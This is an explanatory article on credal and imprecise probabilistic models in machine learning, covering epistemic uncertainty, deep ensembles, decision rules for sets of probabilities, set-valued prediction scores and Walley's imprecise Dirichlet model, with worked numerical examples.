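# Credal and imprecise probabilistic models in machine learning

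## What it means to predict with a set of probabilities

A credal model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose prediction is a set of probability distributions. An ordinary classifier takes a photograph and outputs one distribution, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. A credal model might output every distribution that gives "cat" between 50% and 90%, and a wide range means that the model has little evidence. The underlying theory, imprecise probability, is older than modern machine learning. Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) are two of its main texts. Researchers now build such sets from counts, graphical models and neural networks, mostly hoping that the width of the set will show when to withhold an answer and when an input is unlike anything in the training data.

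Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, while a second has never been tossed and may be bent. The probability of heads on the next toss of the first coin is 1/2, on good evidence. The usual answer for the second is also 1/2, because there is no reason to favour either side. Although the two probabilities are the same, it would be worth tossing the second coin a few times before betting on it, whereas a few more tosses of the first would be a waste of time.

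A set of probabilities can distinguish a coin that landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses from a coin about which nothing is known. For the first coin, a reasonable set of probabilities of heads runs from about 0.47 to 0.53, the usual 95% confidence interval. For the second, it runs from 0 to 1. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) makes the same point with a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias. It cites the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances and knowing that they are equal "two quite different states of knowledge".

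### Credal sets, bounds and two kinds of uncertainty

A credal set is a closed, usually convex, set of probability distributions that a model treats as plausible. A closed set includes its boundary, so smallest and largest values exist. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability of rain is 1 minus the lower probability of no rain, because the distribution that makes rain most likely also makes no rain least likely. An ordinary model has only one distribution in its set, so its lower and upper probabilities are equal.

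The two coins also illustrate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty about an outcome remains even when its true probabilities are known, and almost all the uncertainty about the first coin is of this kind. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true probabilities, and more information can in principle reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate epistemic uncertainty by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but could find it in a dictionary.

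The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the information available to the model. When two classes overlap on a single measurement, the overlap looks like irreducible noise, but a second measurement may separate them completely. Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026) give another example in *Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, their slides for a summer school on imprecise probability. The sequence 116, 304, 194, 341, ... looks random, but each number is the previous one times 237, modulo 971, so a reader who knows the rule can predict each next number with certainty. Someone who does not know the process behind the data therefore cannot tell how much of the apparent noise is irreducible.

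### The Bayesian alternative

Bayesian statistics represents epistemic uncertainty with a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. The prior assigns a weight to each candidate distribution. For the coins, the candidates are all possible chances of heads, and a common prior weights them equally. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of the observed data under that candidate, then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. For the first coin, the posterior is a narrow spike around 1/2, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. The second coin has no data, so its posterior is still the flat prior.

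To predict the next toss, a Bayesian averages the candidates' predictions, weighted by the posterior. This gives 1/2 for both coins, even though their posteriors differ. The difference affects the predictions once new data arrive. A head on the next toss would move the prediction from 1/2 to 2/3 for the untossed coin, but only to 0.5005 for the other. The example is therefore an argument against reporting a single number, but not yet against Bayesian methods, because the posterior still contains the difference.

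In a neural network the candidates are settings of the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights where an ordinary network has fixed values. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, so practitioners approximate it, draw M settings of the weights w₁, …, w_M, run the input x through each resulting network and take the plain average:

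p(y | x) ≈ (1/M) × [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_M)]

*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the second-order distribution has by then been reduced to equal weights on a short list of predictions, ten in the paper's experiments.

The usual stand-in is an even simpler method, the deep ensemble, which consists of several neural networks, often five or ten, trained separately on the same task from different random starting points. Their average output is the prediction, and their disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Deep ensembles are only loosely Bayesian. Chau and colleagues explain that under particular priors the members can be treated as draws from different peaks of the posterior, but that ordinary ensemble training is not exact posterior inference. In their paper on *probly*,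 a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) call deep ensembles "non-Bayesian in spirit" and still the standard baseline.

### Three networks

Suppose an ensemble of three networks receives one input that belongs to class 1, 2 or 3.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Network B | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
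| Network C | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.307 | 0.263 |
| Lowest | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Highest | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The ensemble's ordinary prediction is the mean, (0.43, 0.307, 0.263). The mean doesn't show that network A gives class 3 a probability near zero, while network C gives it a higher probability than any other class.

One of two common ways to turn the three predictions into a credal set is to take their convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the three. On a plane, the hull is a triangle with the networks' predictions at its corners. Chau and colleagues interpret it in Bayesian terms, as the set of averages produced by all possible choices of weights on the networks. The mean is the point in the triangle where the weights are equal.

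The second is the interval credal set. It is defined by the lowest and highest probability the networks give each class, here [0.36, 0.55], [0.22, 0.40] and [0.05, 0.40], and contains every distribution that fits all three intervals. It always contains the convex hull and is usually larger. The distribution (0.36, 0.40, 0.24) sums to 1 and fits every interval, but no weighted average of the networks' predictions produces it. An average can give class 1 a probability of 0.36 only if all the weight is on network B, because the other two networks give class 1 a higher probability. But network B gives class 2 a probability of 0.30, not 0.40. In this example the interval credal set is a five-sided region with about four times the area of the triangular convex hull.

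The class intervals also give bounds for events that contain several classes. The lower probability of an event is either the sum of the lower bounds of the classes in it or 1 minus the sum of the upper bounds of the classes outside it, whichever is larger. For "class 2 or class 3" these are 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27 and 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, so the lower probability is 0.45. The upper probability is 1 minus the lower probability of class 1, or 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

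The convex hull gives this event the same bounds. With three classes, this holds for every event, because each event is either a single class or everything except a single class. The extra area will still matter for choosing a class from the set. All three networks, and every weighted average of them, rate class 1 above class 2, but the extra area includes (0.36, 0.40, 0.24), which reverses the order. Intervals are convenient because two numbers per class describe the set, however many networks went into it.

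### Set or distribution?

The argument for keeping the three predictions as a set, without weights, is that nobody has evidence for the weights. Each network in a deep ensemble of three counts for one third only because there are three networks. Chau and colleagues remark that an ensemble already supplies a collection of predictions, so there is no need to read a second-order distribution into it.

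Hüllermeier and Waegeman add an older objection, that no distribution is really neutral. Probabilities must sum to 1, so raising one candidate's probability lowers another's, whereas a set can add a candidate without affecting the rest. Equal weights also depend on how someone describes the problem. For example, a cube might be known only to have a side between 1 and 2 centimetres, and so a volume between 1 and 8 cubic centimetres. A uniform distribution over the side gives a 65% chance that the volume is in the lower half of its range, while a uniform distribution over the volume gives 50%. Ignorance about the side is also ignorance about the volume, so one of the two "neutral" priors must contain an unstated assumption, and there is no way to tell which.

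The argument for using a distribution is that a set discards how many networks made each prediction. Suppose 99 of 100 networks give an event a probability of 0.9 and one gives it 0.2. The interval is [0.2, 0.9], and it would be the same if the networks had split 50 to 50, even though the average would drop from 0.893 to 0.55. Worse, training more networks may well widen the interval but can never narrow it, so a single failed training run can leave it permanently too wide.

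Using a set of probabilities can also make learning difficult, a problem that Lassiter raised in 2020 and Hüllermeier and Waegeman discuss. If we represent complete ignorance about the untossed coin by the set of all possible priors and apply Bayes' rule to each one, some priors are so extreme that a thousand tosses hardly change them. The bounds therefore stay practically at 0 and 1 whatever the results. A smaller set of priors avoids this but requires a sharp line between the priors included and those left out, and any such line looks arbitrary. Lassiter therefore prefers a distribution over the candidates.

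Lassiter's objection is serious for anyone who starts from a set of priors, but much less so for three networks that have already learned from data. The complaint about lost frequencies is stronger for the networks. Even so, if 99 of 100 training runs end at 0.9, that is evidence about where training tends to end up, but it does not mean there is a 99% chance that 0.9 is right.

Keeping a set of probabilities instead of averaging them can matter when the model may decline to answer or ask for more data, which are the uses people have in mind for credal sets. It doesn't matter for a forced choice, as some Bayesians point out, because only the averaged probability enters the expected payoff. Chau and colleagues describe the difference between the two approaches as one between asking how to spread plausibility over the candidate models and asking which candidates to keep. Which question is more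 useful can then be measured.

### How to test an uncertainty estimate

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty are hard to evaluate because the true value can't be observed. Most tests are therefore indirect. They reduce each prediction to a single uncertainty score and check whether the score is useful for some purpose.

In selective prediction, the model withholds its answers on the inputs with the highest uncertainty scores, and the tester measures its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model gets eight inputs out of ten right. If the two errors have the two highest scores, accuracy rises from 80% to 89% when the model withholds one answer and to 100% when it withholds two. With random scores, accuracy stays at 80% on average. The accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy against the share of withheld answers. The area under this curve, AUARC, is the usual summary.

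AUARC depends on the quality of both the score and the model, so a classifier that is right 95% of the time gets an AUARC of about 0.95 even from random scores. Wang and colleagues warn that high accuracy also leaves little room for a better score to raise AUARC. They compute all the scores from the same networks so that differences in model quality don't affect the comparison.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether an uncertainty score can distinguish inputs like the training data from inputs of another kind. A typical test trains a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, and then mixes pictures of house numbers into the test images. The result is reported as AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores as more uncertain than a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. House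 numbers are an extreme case of something the network has never seen, so the test is a sensible proxy for epistemic uncertainty. It is still limited, because a score that detects house numbers well could do poorly on an odd-looking cat.

First-order data, in which each input comes with a distribution over labels, for example from many annotators, allow a more direct check. The best-known dataset is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson and colleagues introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). It contains 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports 47 to 63 judgments per image. ChaosNLI is a counterpart for text, with many people's judgments on how one statement relates to another.

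The votes carry information. In the 2019 experiments, every network trained on them was more accurate than its counterpart trained on single labels, and far less confident when it was wrong. Those networks are now outdated, and recent work often uses the votes to evaluate models. For example, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* trains on ordinary labels and uses the human votes only at test time.

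With such data, a tester can check whether the true label distribution lies inside the predicted credal set. Credal coverage is the share of inputs for which it does. Suppose 50 people label the input from the three-network example and split 25, 15 and 10 across the classes, which gives the distribution (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). The interval credal set contains this distribution. The convex hull does not, because any weighted average of the networks' predictions that gives class 1 a probability of 0.50 gives class 2 at least 0.347.

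With about 50 votes, a share near one half has a standard error of about 0.07, so chance alone can move the observed distribution into or out of a narrow set.

A method can achieve full coverage by always predicting the set of all distributions, but that prediction is useless. Testers therefore also report efficiency, which measures how small, and so how informative, the predicted sets are. When Hofman and colleagues compared credal methods on CIFAR-10H, the methods that predicted larger sets had higher coverage, as expected.

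## How a credal set becomes an answer or an abstention

A classifier with a single distribution usually returns the most probable class. With a credal set, there may be no single most probable class, because the distributions in the set can rank different classes first. In the three-network example, A and B give class 1 the highest probability, while C gives the highest to class 3. The classifier then needs a rule that either picks one class anyway or returns every class it can't rule out.

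### Four decision rules

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares the commonly used decision rules. In what follows, a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, so the expected value of naming a class is its probability. The notation p(i) means the probability of class i under a distribution p, and every minimum and maximum is taken over the distributions in the credal set.

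- Interval dominance drops class j if some other class i has a lower probability above j's upper probability, or min p(i) > max p(j).
- Maximality drops class j if some other class i is more probable than j under every distribution in the set, or min [p(i) − p(j)] > 0.
- E-admissibility keeps class j if at least one distribution in the set makes it the most probable class, ties included.
- Gamma-maximin picks the class with the highest lower probability, which is the best choice if the worst distribution in the set is the true one.

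For decisions with other payoffs, the expected payoff takes the place of the probability. The rules give these answers for the three networks:

| Rule | Convex hull | Interval credal set |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Maximality | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| E-admissibility | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Gamma-maximin | 1 | 1 |

Interval dominance keeps all three classes because the highest lower probability is 0.36, for class 1, and the other two classes both have an upper probability of 0.40. Maximality compares two classes under the same distribution, so on the convex hull it drops class 2, which is less probable than class 1 under every distribution in the hull. It keeps class 3 because network C gives that class a probability 0.02 higher than class 1. In the interval credal set, class 2 is the most probable class under the distribution (0.36, 0.40, 0.24), so neither maximality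 nor E-admissibility can drop it. Gamma-maximin picks class 1, as the averaged ensemble does.

An example from Troffaes shows what interval dominance misses. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 4.1 on heads but loses 0.3 on tails. The first bet's expected payoff is between 1.12 and 2.80, and the second's is between about 0.93 and 2.78. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance keeps both bets. But the first bet has the higher expected payoff whenever the probability of heads is below 0.75. Since that probability is at most 0.70, maximality drops the second bet.

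Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is maximal and that every maximal option survives interval dominance. As the credal set shrinks, all three rules return the same number of options or fewer. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke (2022) explain in *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* that if the true distribution is in the credal set, all three rules guarantee that the answer contains the most probable class for the input under that distribution, though the input may still belong to another class.

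### A class that is maximal but never the best

Maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are only two options, but can differ when there are three. Suppose the credal set is the convex hull of two networks' predictions, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Every distribution in this set gives class 2 a probability of 0.3. Classes 1 and 3 share the remaining 0.7, so one of them has at least 0.35. Class 2 is therefore never the most probable class, so it is not E-admissible. It is still maximal, because neither of the other classes is more probable than class 2 under every distribution: class 1 is less probable in the second network's prediction, and class 3 is less probable in the first's.

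Gamma-maximin chooses class 2 here, since its lower probability is 0.3 and the other two have 0.1. This looks odd because class 2 is not the most probable class under any distribution in the set. Tossing a fair coin between classes 1 and 3 also does better, with a 35% chance of being right under every distribution in the hull, against 30% for class 2. Troffaes uses an argument of this kind in favour of E-admissibility, because no random mixture of other options can beat an E-admissible option under every distribution. Someone who can't choose at random and fears the worst case may still reasonably prefer class 2.

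### What the rules cost

For a general credal set described by linear constraints, computing each lower or upper expectation requires solving a linear program, which means minimising a linear function subject to such constraints. With k options, gamma-maximin requires solving k of these programs. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance*, count 2k − 1 programs for interval dominance, because it only compares each option's upper expectation with the lower expectation of the gamma-maximin choice. E-admissibility requires k larger programs.

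Maximality compares options in pairs, which takes up to k(k − 1) programs, or 999,000 for 1,000 classes. The same three researchers halved that number in an earlier paper, *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019). They take any one distribution from the credal set and sort the options by expected payoff under it. An option can't beat a higher-ranked one under every distribution, so half of the comparisons are unnecessary. Troffaes had suggested first removing clearly inferior options with interval dominance, but in the 2019 benchmarks the sorted algorithm was fastest without that step.

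The computation is much easier for ensembles. The minimum of a linear function over a convex hull occurs at a corner, so with ten networks it is enough to check ten predictions, and three of the four rules need no linear programs. E-admissibility is the exception, because a weighted average can make a class the most probable even if no single network does. If the two networks above had predicted (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), their equal-weight average would be (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which makes class 2 the most probable.

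The number of options can still be a problem when an answer has many parts. A classifier that attaches 20 yes-or-no labels to a document has about a million possible answers, which is far too many to compare in pairs. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke found a much faster exact method for when the loss is the number of wrong labels.

### Abstaining below a threshold

A Bayesian classifier can also abstain, and the standard method is the reject option. An error has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a loss of d, which for two classes lies between 0 and 1/2. If the most probable class has probability p\*, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p\*, so the classifier should abstain whenever p\* < 1 − d. With d = 0.2, it answers only when p\* is at least 0.8.

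Corani and Antonucci (2012), in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, point out that the reject option is quite different from returning several classes. Suppose ten networks must choose between two classes, and all ten give class 1 a probability of 0.55. The reject option abstains, but the four credal rules all return class 1 alone, although that answer will be wrong 45% of the time even if the networks' probabilities are exactly right.

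Suppose nine networks give class 1 a probability of 0.98 and the tenth gives it 0.02. The average is 0.884, so the reject option returns class 1. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility return both classes, because the tenth network gives class 2 a probability of 0.98.

So the reject option responds to a low probability, whereas the credal rules respond to disagreement about which class is most probable. Corani and Antonucci argue that a fair comparison requires the credal classifier to take into account the penalty for abstaining, d. They propose that it also abstain whenever the lower probability of the top class is below 1 − d, which amounts to gamma-maximin with "abstain" as an extra option of utility 1 − d. The credal classifier then abstains in both examples. In general, it abstains on every input where the reject option does, and on some others.

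The extra abstentions can increase expected loss. If the average of 0.884 is accurate, answering has an expected loss of 0.116, while abstaining has a loss of 0.2. Abstaining is better only if the majority is wrong more than 20% of the time on inputs where one network in ten disagrees this strongly, and the theory doesn't establish whether it is. In experiments from 2022, Carranza Alarcón and Destercke found that their credal method coped better than rejection thresholds as they removed training data, but those experiments did not involve today's large models.

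### What a set of classes is worth

A classifier that returns "1 or 3" may include the true class without identifying it, so comparing it with an ordinary classifier requires a score for sets. The simplest such score, discounted accuracy, gives a set of k classes 1/k if it contains the true class and 0 if it doesn't.

*Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives this score from a betting game. The bookmaker accepts only bets on single classes, so a classifier that returns k classes has to pick one of them, possibly at random. The bookmaker may assume any true frequencies for the k classes. If the classifier favours one class, the true class may usually be another. Picking uniformly at random therefore gives the best guaranteed result, winning 1/k of the time when the set contains the true class.

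Discounted accuracy therefore gives a set the same average score as a random guess from its members. This is harsh, as Zaffalon and colleagues admit. A classifier that always picks one class from the same set scores higher as soon as it does even slightly better than chance. They illustrate the problem with two physicians, one who diagnoses at random and one who always lists every possible disease. Both get the same average score, although the second is honest about knowing nothing.

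Their remedy is risk aversion. With two possible diagnoses, the honest physician earns exactly 1/2 on every patient, while the guesser earns 0 or 1. Anyone who dislikes variability should prefer the steady 1/2. In *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (2012), the journal version, they again combine an objective part with one that depends on the decision maker's risk aversion. Two curves have become standard, with x standing for the discounted accuracy of a single prediction:

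u65(x) = 1.6x − 0.6x²

u80(x) = 2.2x − 1.2x²

Both leave 0 and 1 unchanged. The names come from the value of a correct pair, which rises from 0.5 to 0.65 or 0.80. A correct set of three classes gets 0.467 or 0.60 instead of 0.333. (A footnote in Corani and Antonucci's paper has the two formulas the wrong way round.)

### Sets without a credal set

With such a score, a Bayesian can return sets as well. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, show how to find the best one. The expected score of a set is the value of a correct set of that size times the probability that the set contains the true class. For any given size, the best set consists of the most probable classes, so with K classes there are only K candidates to check. For the average of the three networks, the candidates score as follows:

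| Set | Probability of containing the true class | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| 1, 2 | 0.737 | 0.368 | 0.479 | 0.589 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.600 |

Discounted accuracy favours a single class, and Mortier and colleagues prove that no set can have a higher expected discounted accuracy than the most probable class. Under u65 the best answer is {1, 2}, and under u80 it is all three classes. With two classes, u65 and u80 are reject options with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80.

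Under u65, the Bayesian answer includes class 2, which no network rates highest, and leaves out class 3, which network C rates highest. The credal answer, from E-admissibility on the convex hull, was {1, 3}. Neither method is mistaken, because the Bayesian answer collects classes that are likely to be true, while the credal answer collects classes that might be the best single guess. A doctor deciding which diseases to test for would probably want the Bayesian answer. The credal answer is more useful for deciding whether to trust the top class.

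Returning several classes does not by itself justify a credal set, because a single distribution can also produce a set of classes. *Credal Ensembling in Multi-Class Classification* (Nguyen, Zhang and Destercke, 2025) turns an ensemble into either one representative distribution or a credal classifier. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the representative distribution to find the best set in about the time it takes to sort the classes. It also allows partial credit for useful errors. For example, if a drone mistakes one leaf disease for another on the same kind of plant, the farm may still get a visit from the right expert.

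### When the score decides the winner

The choice between these scores can change which classifier ranks higher. Suppose an ordinary classifier and a credal classifier each label the same 100 inputs, and there are two possible classes. On 80 inputs, both give the same single answer, and 72 of those answers are right. On the other 20, the credal classifier returns both classes, while the ordinary classifier picks one and is right 14 times.

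| Score | Ordinary classifier | Credal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted accuracy | 86 | 82 |
| u65 | 86 | 85 |
| u80 | 86 | 88 |

The ordinary classifier does better under the first two scores and worse under u80. The 80 easy inputs make no difference. On the 20 hard inputs, its accuracy is 70%, which is more than the first two scores give for a correct pair but less than u80 gives.

Zaffalon and colleagues found the same problem in 2011 with real data on chess endgames. They compared naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with its credal counterpart, the naive credal classifier, using training sets of 5 to 150 examples. On the inputs for which the credal classifier returned both classes, naive Bayes was right between 59% and 65% of the time. The credal classifier scored slightly higher when returning both classes earned 0.65, but naive Bayes would have scored slightly higher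 at 0.60. The classifiers are outdated, but the same problem arises for any model evaluated with these scores.

Risk aversion is also a weaker reason for rewarding sets when the decision maker cares about the total over many predictions, as an online trader might, and not about one diagnosis, because good and bad luck average out. Zaffalon and colleagues calculate that, for the logarithmic utility they study, the advantage of listing every class over guessing at random grows until the number of predictions equals the number of classes, and then shrinks towards zero. For a system that labels thousands of images a day, the better reason to value a pair of classes is that somebody can use it, for example by checking two diagnoses instead of twenty. How useful this is depends on the application, so *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) lets users set the trade-off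 between accuracy and precision when they compare Bayesian, ensemble and credal classifiers.

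## The imprecise Dirichlet model: from counts to probability intervals

The simplest credal sets come from counts. Suppose someone draws ten marbles from a bag, putting each one back, and gets seven blue, two green and one red. The imprecise Dirichlet model turns these counts into an interval for the probability of each colour, and the intervals narrow with more draws. Walley (1996) introduced the model in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* for problems where even the possible colours are unknown at the start.

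### Virtual observations

The model extends an ordinary Bayesian one. Suppose the bag contains K colours in unknown proportions θ₁, …, θ_K. The usual prior over these proportions is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α_k for each colour and a density proportional to

θ₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × θ_K^(α_K − 1)

A sequence of draws with counts n₁, …, n_K has probability θ₁^n₁ × … × θ_K^n_K. Bayes' rule multiplies this probability by the Dirichlet prior density, which adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution with parameters α_k + n_k. The prior parameters therefore work like counts, and statisticians often describe them as virtual observations made before the real ones.

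Let s be the total number of virtual observations and t_k the share that belongs to colour k, so that α_k = s × t_k. After N real draws, the probability that the next marble has colour k is

(n_k + s × t_k) / (N + s)

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency, with weight N, and the prior guess t_k, with weight s. The uniform prior assigns equal density to all combinations of proportions and is equivalent to adding one virtual observation per colour. For the ten draws above, it gives estimates of 8/13, 3/13 and 2/13, or about 0.615, 0.231 and 0.154.

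### Letting the split vary

A Dirichlet prior requires a choice of s and a choice of how to split s among the colours. The split is especially hard to defend when nobody knows anything about the bag. Walley therefore fixes s and allows every split, which gives a set of priors, and applies Bayes' rule to each of them. The probability of colour k rises with t_k, so it is lowest as t_k approaches 0 and highest as t_k approaches 1:

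lower probability = n_k / (N + s)

upper probability = (n_k + s) / (N + s)

The lower bound gives all the virtual observations to other colours, and the upper bound gives them all to colour k. Before the first draw, the interval is [0, 1] for every colour. Its width after N draws is s / (N + s), so s is also the number of real draws needed to halve the initial width. The bounds for the ten marbles, and for a hundred draws with counts of 70, 20 and 10, are as follows:

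| | 10 draws, s = 1 | 10 draws, s = 2 | 100 draws, s = 1 | 100 draws, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.636–0.727 | 0.583–0.750 | 0.693–0.703 | 0.686–0.706 |
| Green | 0.182–0.273 | 0.167–0.333 | 0.198–0.208 | 0.196–0.216 |
| Red | 0.091–0.182 | 0.083–0.250 | 0.099–0.109 | 0.098–0.118 |
| Width | 0.091 | 0.167 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

The corners of the credal set are the predictions that put all the virtual observations in one colour. For ten draws and s = 2, these are (9, 2, 1)/12, (7, 4, 1)/12 and (7, 2, 3)/12. The interval credal set was larger than the convex hull in the three-network example, but here the two are the same because the lower bounds leave a probability of s / (N + s) unassigned and the model allows every way of distributing it.

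### Why the list of colours should not matter

Walley's main argument for the model is a principle now called representation invariance: the bounds for an event should not depend on how someone divides the possibilities into categories. If nobody knows which colours are in the bag, any list of them is partly arbitrary. The tutorial *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) uses Walley's example of six draws, which are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red.

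With the uniform prior, the probability that the next marble is red depends on the list of categories. It is 2/8 = 0.25 if the categories are "red" and "other", 2/9 = 0.22 if they are red, blue and green, and 2/16 = 0.125 if the list includes seven more, undrawn colours. Dividing red into ten shades and leaving everything else as "other" raises it to 11/17 = 0.65. With long enough lists, the probability can take almost any value between 0 and 1 for the same six marbles.

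The imprecise Dirichlet model gives red an interval of [1/7, 2/7] for s = 1 and [1/8, 3/8] for s = 2, whatever list of colours is used. This is because merging two colours adds up their real and virtual observations but leaves s unchanged, and the set of priors already contains every way of splitting s among the colours. The interval for s = 1 also has a Bayesian interpretation. In 1947 Perks proposed a prior that divides a single virtual observation equally among the categories, and Bernard shows that the probability it gives red ranges over the same interval as the list changes.

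The problem with the uniform prior grows with the number of classes, because a classifier with 1,000 classes starts with 1,000 virtual observations. Recent neural networks still use this prior. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025), each network starts with one virtual observation per class. It then adds learned amounts of evidence that vary with the input, whereas the marble example adds counts.

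Before any draws, symmetry requires treating all colours alike, and the embedding principle requires an event's prior probability to stay the same when someone refines the list of colours. No single distribution satisfies both, since symmetry gives red 1/2 on a list of two colours and 1/3 on a list of three. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, recount Walley's proof that only the interval [0, 1] satisfies both.

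The set of all possible priors also starts from [0, 1], but no amount of data narrows that interval. The imprecise Dirichlet model's interval does narrow, because the model is uninformative only about the next marble, a state Walley calls near-ignorance. With two colours and s = 1, the upper probability before any draws that the first two marbles differ is 1/4, although a bag with equal proportions would make it 1/2. Dirichlet priors with a small s favour lopsided bags, and this assumption allows a few draws to narrow the interval.

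In *Learning from multinomial data*, Coolen and Augustin (2005) reject representation invariance. They argue that a finer list of categories should make predictions less precise, because the same number of draws then provides less information about each category. In their alternative model, a pointer spins on a wheel that has one unbroken segment for each colour. Each draw marks a line on the wheel, so n draws cut it into n slices, which they treat as equally probable. A slice between two lines of the same colour certainly belongs to that colour, while a colour drawn only once has no certain slice.

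Suppose four draws give red, yellow, blue and white. If someone records all four colours, the wheel gives "red or yellow" an interval of [0, 1] on the next draw. If they record only two categories, with two marbles in "red or yellow" and two in "other", the interval is [0.25, 0.75]. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1 gives [0.4, 0.6] in both cases. The wheel's intervals are wider, but Coolen and Augustin acknowledge that Walley's model applies to a wider range of questions and makes it easier to include prior knowledge.

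### How many virtual observations?

Nobody has established the right value of s. As s approaches 0, the model reproduces the observed frequencies, so after one red marble it assigns probability 1 to the whole bag being red. As s grows without limit, the model stops learning. Walley suggests 1 or 2. Bernard reviews several arguments for these values and calls the problem "not settled yet".

One argument for s = 1 comes from conventional significance tests. Suppose a treatment succeeds in 8 trials out of 10, and the hypothesis is that its success rate is at most one half. The p-value, or probability of a result at least this extreme if the rate is exactly one half, depends on when the experimenter planned to stop and whether the observed result counts as extreme. Bernard finds values from 11/1024 to 56/1024, or about 0.011 to 0.055. With s = 1, the lower and upper posterior probabilities of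 the hypothesis are exactly the ends of this range. For two categories, then, the interval from the model with s = 1 contains the p-values given by the standard tests.

For many categories, Bernard leans towards s = 2, partly because estimating an average from numerical data requires s to be at least 2 if the set of priors is to include one under which every value of the average is equally plausible. Inferences with either s = 1 or s = 2 can still seem too confident. Coolen and Augustin list objections from the published discussion of Walley's paper, including that after one marble is drawn from an unknown bag, the lower probability that the next has the same colour is 1/(1 + s), which is 1/2 for s = 1 and 1/3 for s = 2.

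The reliability study *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that with s = 2 the model learns too fast from zero counts, and recommends a range of values for s. A range also helps when there is real prior knowledge. Suppose experts expect a component to fail in half of all trials, and s may be anything from 1 to 10. After five failures in ten trials, the prediction is 0.5 for every s. After no failures in ten trials, it ranges from 0.045 to 0.25. The interval is wide only when the data differ from what the experts expected. The drawback is that the user must choose two numbers instead of one.

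### Categories with no observations

A colour that nobody has drawn keeps a lower probability of 0, however many draws there are. Nguyen's lecture slides, *Uncertainty reasoning and machine learning*, give the bounds for a coin that never lands heads. With s = 2, the interval for heads is [0, 0.5] after two tosses and [0, 0.000001] after two million. The lower bound means only that the data are compatible with heads never happening, not that heads is impossible. Still, the zeros cause problems in classifiers that multiply many such probabilities, because one zero makes the whole product zero.

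For a dangerous event, the upper bound matters more, and it can be too low. After 100 trials without the event, the upper probability is 0.0196 for s = 2, but an event with a true probability of 0.02 has a 13% chance of not occurring in 100 trials.

### What the width leaves out

The width s / (N + s) depends only on the number of draws and the choice of s. If ten draws produce ten different colours, the next marble is quite likely to be another new colour, whereas ten blue marbles suggest that the bag holds only one colour. Coolen and Augustin point out that Walley's model nonetheless gives "a new colour" the same interval in both cases, [0, 1/11] for s = 1. Their wheel model gives [0, 1] after ten different colours and [0, 0.1] after ten blue marbles. These intervals are clearly more sensible here, and they differ from Walley's because the wheel model does not satisfy representation invariance.

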